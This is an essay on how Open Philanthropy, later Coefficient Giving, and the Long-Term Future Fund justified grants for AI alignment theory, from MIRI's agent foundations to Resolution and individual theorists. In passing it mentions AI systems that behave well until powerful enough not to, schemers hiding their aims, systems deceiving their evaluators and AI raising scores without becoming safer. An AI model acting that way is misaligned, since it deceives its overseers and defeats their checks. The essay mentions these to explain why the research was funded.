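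A commenter who worked in machine learning replied that the silence of AI researchers meant little, because they had not been considering the problems. That answers Dewey's point about the wider field but not his point about the advisors. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected to the choice of advisors because all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and two worked at OpenAI, so they might share a blind spot. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better. Wei Dai named eight people, all from a forum devoted to agent foundations, who might have brought the opposite bias along with their expertise.

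### Could AI learn to reason from people instead?

The largest disagreement was about the alternative to starting with a theory of reasoning. Dewey, drawing heavily on Christiano's writing, favoured training a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The training would not have to be perfect. Even a system with a very vague idea of what people want can guess that they would not approve of being killed, and that it should ask when it is unsure. Christiano compared the right behaviour to a point in a large crater of good-enough behaviour, where designers only have to land somewhere inside the crater.

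This approach suited the AI research of the time, so Dewey would have been very surprised if nobody could apply it to early advanced systems. It also did not require researchers to foresee and solve every important problem of reasoning before they built anything. If a lack of theory turned out to be dangerous, he thought some of the failures would probably appear in weaker systems, where alert researchers could learn from them. He made an exception for systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to do otherwise, since that failure would not appear in weaker systems.

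Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better partly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Competition was also a problem, since a system that avoids a powerful but dangerous way of reasoning because people disapprove of it may lose to one whose owners don't care. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already at the stage of writing code, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in much the same way as machine learning systems. Dewey granted that Wei Dai had a point about scrutiny, but still found the reasons for Christiano's approach more solid and much easier to understand.

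MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic about learning from people. Christiano gave his approach roughly even odds of working and thought MIRI believed it obviously could not work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted most of that description. If MIRI was right, Dewey should not have cut his estimate from 20% to 10%, and the theory deserved more support even though its prospects were poor. But MIRI's evidence was, in Christiano's paraphrase, "really complicated and subtle", which gave a funder little basis for a decision.

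### What does a funder have to believe?

Much of the confusion arises because defenders of the theory argue for different conclusions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that defenders were often unclear about which case they were making. The most modest case is that the research produces some useful understanding, for example of how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. The more ambitious cases all include the claim that people cannot align AI smarter than themselves without the theory. Rice and Manheim observe that the modest case is easier to defend but doesn't help anyone divide money between research agendas. To do that, a funder also needs to know what additional funding would achieve.

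| Claim | What it means | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is helpful | Its results would make advanced AI safer | A small grant, if the claim has a reasonable chance of being true and few others would pay |
| Theory is necessary | Nobody can make advanced AI safe without it | A large programme, but only if researchers can finish in time and more money would speed them up |
| Theory is the best use of the next dollar | A further dollar reduces risk more here than elsewhere | Further funding until the claim stops being true |

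A funder can make a small grant without believing that theory is necessary or that it deserves most of the budget, because the first dollars may be the best use of money for their option value alone. To make a large grant, the funder must also believe that the later dollars are well spent. A funder who thinks the theory is necessary may still refuse if the work looks hopeless or already has all the money it can use.

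Dewey thought other funders were unlikely to support MIRI's theory, and MIRI could expand with more money, whereas much other safety research also needed a lot of staff time from Open Philanthropy. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of AI researchers who understood the risks, and MIRI's theory attracted few of them. He wanted enough funding to keep gathering evidence about whether the theory applied, and to let AI researchers come across it and perhaps become advocates. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so this option value argument left him ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

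One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same number and thought that if a topic had a 10% chance of being instrumental in averting catastrophe, everyone available should work on it. Neither conclusion follows from the 10% alone. Dewey's figure applies only if the theory has already matured, so it leaves out the chance that researchers finish it in time and how much one more researcher would raise that chance. If the chance of finishing in time were 20%, to use a made-up figure, the overall chance that the theory helps would be 2%.

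MIRI later lost confidence on this point. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

### How have Dewey's premises fared?

Dewey doubted the theory most for advanced AI that resembled the machine learning of 2017, and deep learning still dominates. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most approaches seeking principled guarantees either avoid neural networks or train them in nonstandard ways. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of alignment research, concludes that developers have come much closer to human-level general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

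Dewey's hopes for learning from people have a more mixed record. Developers adopted a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. At OpenAI, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from demonstrations. But Ngo points out that Christiano's argument for safety relied heavily on imitating people, while the engineers added feedback because it improved performance. The method's success is therefore better evidence that it is useful than that it would keep a much more capable system safe.

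Recent assessments of alignment are also mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports that its author has become less pessimistic, mainly because of the properties of language models, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done. These are personal judgements, not measurements. They suggest that Dewey was right to expect progress without MIRI's theory, but not that this progress will be enough.

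Nothing else has supplied the understanding MIRI wanted, either. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* says that a formal solution to corrigibility is not on track, and that the state of the art involves describing the AI's desired personality in ordinary language. Soares still thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are dim without a science of artificial minds. But in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he adds that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. That is a problem even for the modest claim that theory helps.

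The success of deep learning has also changed what a useful theory would have to do. Rice and Manheim distinguish two aims with a little logic. Let P(x) mean that people understand AI system x well enough to predict how it will act. A theory for building safe AI from the ground up needs only one such system:

there exists an x for which P(x) is true

A theory for predicting whatever AI others build needs much more:

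P(x) is true for every x

MIRI could once hope to succeed with its own design. Now that companies train neural networks, a theory that fits only other designs would go unused unless someone persuaded the companies to switch. Ngo supports agent foundations as a way to align the networks that companies would build anyway. That requires less than a theory of every possible AI, but the theory has to cover systems that nobody designed to be easy to understand. An early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on a related essay by Ngo, was more sceptical and called the field extremely fun but not closely connected to the AI now under development.

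In 2017 Dewey thought he would be most likely to raise his estimate if someone successfully applied a theory of this kind to the AI of the time. Someone in the discussion suggested AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which faces a form of logical uncertainty because it has to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish. A theory that explained how such a program fails would have been good evidence for MIRI's approach. Theorists can now try the same test on far more capable systems.

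## Why did Open Philanthropy later give MIRI more money, and what theory does it fund now?

In October 2017, a little over a year after its $500,000 grant, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That came to $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year it had declined to provide in 2016. Yet Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, based on the balance of its technical advisors' opinions.

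### How one review changed the decision

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money mostly because of a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety whom at least one of its close advisors and the machine learning community generally considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

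The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about how a large grant to MIRI would look. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By late 2017 it had made several more AI safety grants.

The review strengthened the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety, but it did not persuade Open Philanthropy that MIRI was probably right. A single favourable review is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second. Showing that a theory will probably be valuable requires outweighing all the sceptics, but one very good judge who has studied the work and disagrees with them may be enough to show that the chance is worth taking seriously.

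A nontrivial chance can justify a grant if the possible benefit is large enough. Let p be the chance that the research turns out to be extremely valuable, V the benefit if it does, and v the benefit of spending the same money elsewhere. Ignoring any smaller benefits, the grant is the better choice when

p × V > v

If V is 50 times v, the inequality holds for any p above 2%. The 50 is invented, and Open Philanthropy published no figures of this kind. The argument is risky because a funder can justify almost any grant by assuming a large enough V.

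How much the research differs from other work also matters. Suppose the rest of AI safety research has a 60% chance of being enough. A similar project with a 10% chance of success would add nothing if it succeeded only in cases where the rest would have succeeded anyway. An unusual project with an independent 5% chance would succeed in 5% of the cases where the rest fails, raising the overall chance from 60% to 62%. This argument applies the diversity defence to the research itself, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had applied it mainly to MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches.

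One reason to discount the review, though, is that a funder who consults enough experts will eventually find an enthusiast. If each of ten reviewers had a 10% chance of loving a worthless idea, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them loved it. A fluke is less likely here because of the reviewer's reputation and because logical induction was a stronger result than the papers that outsiders had read in 2016. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review, and that the review mattered in combination with MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views, history in the field and similar values to its own.

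The review also resolved only some of the doubts from 2016. Praise for logical induction was mainly evidence that MIRI could do good technical work, and much weaker evidence that advanced AI built with deep learning would need that work.

### What did the 2019 and 2020 grants add?

Open Philanthropy made two more large grants to MIRI for general support:

| Award | Amount | Period | What the amount already includes |
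|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Three yearly payments of $1.25 million |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A top-up of $540,000 in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $6,243,750 from Good Ventures |

The three grants come to $14,106,250, or $14,606,250 with the one from 2016. Two other published figures are already included in these totals. MIRI (2019) announced the second grant as $2,112,500, the amount before the top-up. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, the share of the 2020 grant paid by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The rest was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI received the same amount.

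The total also leaves out two small grants that did not support MIRI's own research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for programmers who wanted to retrain for careers in AI safety. It also sent $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*).

The grants overlapped, which makes the growth in yearly support harder to see. In 2019 MIRI received the last payment of the 2017 grant and the first half of the next one, which together came to about $2.31 million before the top-up. MIRI (2020) then expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy for 2020 and 2021, and said this would cover roughly 60% of its budget. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times what MIRI spent in 2015.

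In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its yearly payments later grew three and a half times, but its share of the budget rose only to about 60%. Much of the increase in payments may simply have followed MIRI's plans to hire more people.

### Why the committee's reasons are hard to read

Open Philanthropy published almost no new reasons for its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. Its page on the 2020 grant, which was almost three times as large, repeats this explanation nearly word for word.

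Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a committee divided money among some of the largest grantees connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The committee's members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations. They read materials that the organisations submitted, met to discuss them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the size of each grant.

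Open Philanthropy chose to average members' votes on grants partly so that a group could get money without majority support. If three of five members vote to give a theory group nothing and two vote to give it $5 million, the average is $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for individual judgement and keep its hits-based approach, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Averaging suits speculative theory, which may have one or two strong supporters and many doubters.

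But the group would also get $2 million if all five members voted for $2 million, so outsiders can't tell a divided committee from one that agrees the work deserves modest support. The amount also depends on the budget and the other grantees, so a grant can grow because there is more money to divide or because another organisation needs less. The $7.7 million therefore doesn't show that the committee thought better of MIRI's theory in 2020 than in 2019.

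Giving the decision to this committee also meant weighing MIRI against other organisations in the effective altruism community, some of which did no technical research. The committee's grants supported all of MIRI's work, including a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships, so $14.6 million is the most Open Philanthropy could have spent on theory at MIRI through these grants.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the committee's limits. It had found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get, and harder to understand each one well enough to oversee it properly. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. A donor who took the 2020 grant to be the result of a second technical review would have made that mistake. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two grantmaking teams.

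### The turn to deep learning

Before then, Open Philanthropy had begun asking for a different kind of research. In October 2021 Asya Bergal posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, which requested proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, helped write it. He and Bergal focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks, though they noted that their account of the risks might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole.

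Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years to work on measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), or making AI truthful and honest. Each proposal had to explain how success would help avoid particular failures, such as a system deceiving the people who evaluate it. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically and required a progress report every six months.

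An agent foundations project would have struggled to meet these conditions, because MIRI could not usually tie a piece of its theory to a particular failure. The call did allow some conceptual work. For example, a project on truthful AI could develop new definitions and concepts if they were useful for machine learning research. This was a version of the conceptual payoff defence, with machine learning researchers as the intended users.

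Open Philanthropy awarded $16.6 million through the call, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. That is more than its four general grants to MIRI combined. The recipients included interpretability researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the University of Toronto.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund theory, though. In 2022 it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) $265,000 in March and $1.25 million over two years in November. ARC is a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had been the most optimistic of the four advisors on MIRI. Open Philanthropy's brief descriptions of the grants emphasise methods that industry could adopt and that would keep working in future machine learning systems, but they do not explain why it wanted to fund theory or how it chose the amounts. As of mid-2025, Open Philanthropy listed only these two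 grants to ARC, so ARC had received about a tenth as much as MIRI.

The small sums may reflect ARC's needs more than the funder's opinion of ARC. Still, the descriptions fit the 2021 call, since they present ARC's research as a way to align the kind of AI companies were already building.

### A principled theory, but of trained models

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for theory again. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months and more available for good applications. One of the request's two main motivations was to find safety methods that would still work for AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy was not confident that any existing method would, and wrote that the problem seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

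The call compared its aim to nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of tested theories and not just trial and error. The comparison slightly overstates the role of theory, since rocket engineers have also learned a lot from explosions. The argument is close to the future guarantee defence, which had played no part in the 2016 decision. But the call asked for ways to predict how a system would act in new situations, or at least whether its actions would be safe enough, rather than for proofs that it was safe.

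Two of the 21 areas came under the heading "Trust from first principles". One of them, which Open Philanthropy marked as a favourite, was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. A model might do something disastrous once in every 100 million outputs. Testers who sampled a million outputs would have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if the model produced a billion outputs a day after release, it would cause about ten disasters a day. Researchers hope to estimate such a small probability from the structure of the model's internal activity, without waiting for the event to turn up in a sample.

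The other area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn one pattern when several would fit its training data equally well. This theory could help explain when training produces a schemer, a system that hides its real aims until it can act on them. Ordinary testing might miss this danger, but researchers could use mathematics to study it.

Open Philanthropy said it would have a high bar for the two areas closest to MIRI's older style of work: conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid these two. Yet it also thought there was an important possibility that none of the approaches under discussion would be enough for superintelligence, which is the usual argument for funding moonshots.

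That argument applies equally to every new agenda, so a funder can accept it and still set a high bar. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, so the bar may partly reflect how hard such proposals were for its staff to judge. Each project also had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The advisors of 2016 had found it hard to see how agent foundations was relevant to deep learning, and relevance to the leading form of deep learning was now a condition of applying.

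### What does Coefficient Giving fund in 2026?

Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving, has committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that does theory. Resolution announced the commitment in July 2026, a month after it was founded. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant so far, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the prover-estimator debate protocol, leads Resolution.

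According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depending on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. It plans to combine experiments with "semiautomated alignment theory", in which AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It wants to find either more trustworthy ways of aligning AI or obstacles that show why alignment is hard.

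Resolution argues that the time is right because the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. It also thinks theorists have more ways to check their results than experimenters who try to raise a score. An AI rewarded for a higher score may find a way to raise it without making anything safer, whereas a proof has to be valid. However, a valid proof can still rest on a false assumption about real models, and the debate theorems share this weakness. Resolution's plan to run experiments alongside the theory is a sensible response.

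Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. One co-founder is Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* identifies it as the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and reports that it will bypass academic peer review to publish quickly. Like the first MIRI grant, this one is partly meant to bring technical people into the field, but the new institute has a co-founder whom mathematicians already admire.

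Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains the general policy behind these grants. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It says it is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before other donors bring in much more money.

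The Resolution and Tsimerman grants could total $170 million, or up to about a sixth of the amount expected for 2026. This is only a rough guide to spending on theory, because Resolution also does experiments and other grantees may do some theory. Coefficient Giving is also backing experimental work heavily, with more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

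Staff time limits what else Coefficient Giving can fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written in May 2026, its staff said they had closed one call for proposals to spend more time looking for founders of new organisations. The gaps they listed were practical, such as scorecards for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more outside auditors. Its open call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, includes research, but a theorist who wants a few years of salary to think about an unusual problem is not an obvious fit for a programme that looks for people to build institutions.

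### How the criteria have changed since 2016

Coefficient Giving judges proposals very differently now than it did in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 after a long technical review. Resolution had a confirmed grant of $160 million six weeks after a first conversation, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days to approve. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

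A faster decision can still be careful, and qualified judges are easier to find than they were for MIRI's work. Several of Coefficient Giving's current grantmakers have done technical safety research, and other specialists can check much of Irving's past work because it uses the standard methods of complexity theory.

In 2016, the advisors doubted MIRI's theory partly because deep learning might produce transformative AI within 20 years. Coefficient Giving now thinks this may happen within a few years, yet it has made its largest safety grant to a group that does theory. These positions are compatible if the new theory applies to deep learning and if AI can speed up the research. Resolution itself argues that AI can speed up the research, but Coefficient Giving did not say in its September announcement how much weight it gave that argument.

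The larger amounts also require a stronger justification. Option value could support a small grant in 2016, but it can hardly support $160 million by itself, especially from a funder that expects to turn down even good proposals in favour of its most important bets. In the announcement, the funder says it makes large early bets where it has "high conviction", but it describes Resolution's work only as "rigorous alignment research" and gives no estimate of its chance of success. Open Philanthropy explained far more of its reasoning publicly in 2016, when it was much less confident and was spending much less.

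## How has the Long-Term Future Fund justified grants to individual theorists?

A theorist could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund for a year's salary without planning to build an institute. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000. For several years, the fund's managers publicly explained many of their decisions, including their doubts about them.

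### How the managers decided

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked for it part time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to fund, such as safety research. The reasoning was that full-time grantmakers seldom know an area well enough to back a neglected idea with conviction.

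In 2019 the fund's managers voted independently and then discussed the results. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), so the published reasons probably overstate the managers' collective enthusiasm.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in their report on the 2023–24 grants, say the fund's general policy was to lean towards a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. Suppose five managers score two proposals out of 5. One gets a 5 and four 3s, averaging 3.4, and the other gets three 4s and two 3s, averaging 3.6. Averaging would favour the second, but the fund's policy would favour the first, on the theory that an enthusiast is more likely than a committee to spot a rare big success. Managers seldom put numbers on the benefits. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that they made rough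 calculations for 5–20% of grants.

Detailed explanations became rarer over time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka, a manager who also ran LessWrong, apologised for shorter write-ups. He blamed the pandemic, but had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about what it could add. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced that grantees could now opt out of public reports. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues said they had more grants to make and too little time, and expected to publish one sentence about most of them. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote at length about roughly 15 of 327 grants. The next 141 grants had seven longer write-ups, none of which concerned theory. The best evidence on why the fund paid theorists therefore comes from 2019 to 2021.

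### Alex Turner: a good researcher on a doubtful topic

In 2019 Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, applied for money to work on a thesis in "limited agent foundations". Turner wanted to design AI systems that pursue a goal without large side effects, so that a machine told to make paperclips would stop at a few thousand. His method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

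adjusted reward = reward for the task − λ × average change in ability to pursue other goals

The penalty counts changes in either direction, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Buying a box of wire hardly affects what the agent could do next, but seizing a steel mill would help it with almost any goal, so the penalty could outweigh the extra paperclips.

The fund gave Turner $30,000. Habryka, who wrote the explanation, thought research on such measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems of alignment, and other researchers he consulted agreed, but he was impressed by how Turner worked. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reprints his reasons: Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, had started on unsolved problems long before finishing the usual preparation, and wrote clearly enough for others to criticise the results.

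Turner's personal qualities could make up for Habryka's own doubts about the topic only because researchers Habryka trusted were excited about the idea itself. Without their enthusiasm, he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size. He worried that money for a weak approach could draw attention away from better ones.

The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in 2020, to study when AI designs would seek power, and $30,000 more in 2021. By then Habryka was still sceptical, but he thought the approach was more likely to yield insights than he had in 2019. He also argued that a promising approach that many people doubt is usually better to fund than one already known to be good, because fewer people would do the work otherwise.

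In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for another year of Turner's research. Bergal and colleagues report that Habryka thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, although he still strongly disagreed with the direction of the research. Turner had shown him to be partly wrong, and he thought rewarding that was more important than paying for work with predictable effects. He mainly regretted that Turner had presented his power-seeking theorems so formally that people overestimated what they proved.

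Habryka had followed Turner's work for four years, so his praise counts for more than the hopes behind a first grant. But only part of that praise was for theory. The 2023 grant was for shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, and for studying the inside of trained models. Habryka singled out Turner's recent experiments on steering language models by altering their internal activity. The increase from $30,000 to $220,000 is a poor measure of enthusiasm because the larger grant covered a full-time salary, which Habryka based on industry pay minus 30%.

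### John Wentworth and "a sort of tenure"

The managers had fewer doubts about John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations. In 2021 the fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Pressure and temperature summarise what matters for predicting whether a tank of gas will burst, so the position of every molecule isn't needed. The hypothesis is that the world contains many such summaries, and that people and trained AI systems will tend to find the same ones. If a network has its own version of a concept such as "person", its designers may be able to locate that concept and use it to specify the system's goals.

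Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not vote. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, wrote the explanation. He expected that understanding abstractions better would help people work out what happens inside AI models, which is the conceptual payoff defence. He was less hopeful that these particular tests would change his mind about how easy alignment would be.

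Hubinger would have supported Wentworth even if he had not liked the project. He wanted researchers who had done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas that others did not find exciting. He also pointed out that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, the MIRI researchers who wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought highly of Wentworth. They were well placed to recognise good work in agent foundations, though they had chosen the field themselves.

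In the same round, Hubinger extended the idea of tenure to Michael Cohen, who had designed a deliberately pessimistic agent with mathematical safety guarantees. The fund gave David Reber $3,273 to build a demonstration with Cohen. Hubinger suspected that the guarantees would fail for deep learning, because developers cannot control what kind of agent their training produces closely enough, but he trusted Cohen's record. Reber soon left the project, and the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take it over. Unlike university tenure, which is permanent and follows a long review, the fund's version was a series of short grants that managers could decline to renew.

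Wentworth kept getting support. In late 2021 the managers recommended $50,000 for six months of open-ended research. A private donor was to pay for it because some of the work might have fallen outside what the charity could fund. The fund also gave $45,000 to Aysajan Eziz, an apprentice of Wentworth's. Habryka had little information about Eziz but considered having more people work with Wentworth a good bet.

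In January 2024 the fund awarded Wentworth $200,000 for a year. Zhang and colleagues list the grant's purpose, which includes building products to test the theory in practice. This would answer a common complaint about agent foundations, that researchers get no feedback from the world. But applicants usually wrote these descriptions themselves, and the fund's managers published no reasons of their own, so outsiders can't tell whether the product plan persuaded the managers or Wentworth's reputation was enough.

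### Paying for work the managers could not judge

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents that is precise enough to prove when such an agent would be safe. When the fund first gave Kosoy $100,000, in November 2020, Habryka had not managed to understand the agenda fully, but it was the grant he was most excited about in that round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). He relied on strong references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. Not all of them considered it the most promising work in alignment, but almost all agreed that it was worth pursuing.

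By 2023 the fund had approved a second $100,000 grant, to cover half of Kosoy's salary for two years while MIRI paid the rest. Habryka had still engaged little with the central theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He guessed that the theory would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works and so help others choose between approaches, but he warned that he did not much trust this guess.

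Habryka did have some evidence of his own, because he could follow Kosoy's many written criticisms of other people's research. If someone finds real errors in work you understand, their other work is more likely to be sound. That is a reasonable way to judge Kosoy's competence, though not the agenda. Kosoy's renewal also adds less evidence than Turner's did, because Habryka knew hardly more about the research than he had at the time of the first grant.

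Some of the earliest theory grants had even less public justification. In 2019 a manager, Alex Zhu, recommended grants to three people for "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts in AI safety precise. One of them, Anand Srinivasan, received $30,000 to develop a way of proving what an AI system can and cannot represent. For example, AlphaGo can represent only positions on a Go board, so it cannot plan a takeover. This was a future guarantee argument, since intuitions about such limits may fail for more powerful systems. Zhu gave much the same reasons for all three grants. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. He disclosed that he had founded a company with Srinivasan. MIRI's researchers were to assess the quality of all three projects.

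MIRI itself received $50,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2020. Habryka trusted its judgement but decided against a large grant because he was unsure what more money would achieve. Helen Toner, who explained the second grant, called MIRI hard to evaluate because its work did not fit an existing discipline, the work's relevance depended on guesses about the future of AI, and MIRI kept much of its research private. She based her support on the team's record, some recent hires and a decision theory paper accepted by a leading philosophy journal, which had judged it as philosophy rather than as a contribution to safety.

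The second grant came two months after Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million award and was about 1% of its size, so it is unlikely to have changed MIRI's plans. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, later explained why such grants were a poor fit for the fund. A $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, while a $4 million one could take more than 60, even if its organisers asked the fund for only $20,000. A small donor also has little influence over a large organisation, whereas a grant to an individual could determine whether that person did the research or took another job.

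People from MIRI were involved in nearly all of these decisions as references, assessors, co-funders or fund managers. Managers with a direct conflict of interest could recuse themselves, but this did not address assumptions the referees shared. The field was so small that the fund had few other experts to ask, and without these referees it may have had to reject any proposal its managers could not follow.

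### Did the managers check the results?

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi, who had a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent alignment research. He planned, among other things, to define "goal-directedness", a term researchers used loosely to describe systems that seem to be trying to achieve something. Adam Gleave, the fund manager responsible for the grant, doubted that anyone would find a universally accepted definition, but he thought the attempts would still expose hidden assumptions and reduce misunderstandings.

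The case for Shimi himself included a literature review that Gleave considered an excellent introduction to the subject. Gleave usually set a high bar for long-term independent research because few people are productive alone. He was reassured that Shimi had finished a PhD, was looking for a permanent job, and talked with Hubinger for about an hour a week. His main worry was that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times. Hubinger took no part in the vote, but later that year he evaluated a further $17,355 for Shimi and called it a "very robustly good grant". He briefly explained that he was still excited about the research but cited no particular result.

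Gleave was more demanding when he renewed support for Joe Collman, who studied debate and related methods of oversight. Collman had found a new problem with debate and proposed splitting a debater into separate agents, one of which would lack some of the information. Gleave would normally have expected a clear record of finished projects after two earlier grants. He gave Collman $35,000 anyway, because work on ambitious problems may not produce quick results, but wrote that he would put more weight on concrete output next time. This partly answers the complaint that option value can justify paying for theory indefinitely.

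The fund also tried paying for theory after it was finished. In October 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for a completed study of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. An AI might pick whichever option scores highest, where each score is the option's true value plus some error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, the chosen option will usually have scored highest because of a huge error, and may be no better than average. By paying afterwards, the fund avoided the risk that the theorists would produce nothing. But only people who can afford to work first and be paid later can do research this way.

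### What happened when money ran short?

The fund became much more selective in 2023:

| Period | Paid out | Grants | Average grant | Share of all applications accepted | Share accepted, leaving out quick rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 – April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | About $37,000 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 – March 2024 | $5.36 million | 141 | About $38,000 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

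The first period was longer, but monthly spending also fell from about $760,000 to $490,000. The average grant stayed roughly the same size, and the fund made about 13 grants a month instead of 20.

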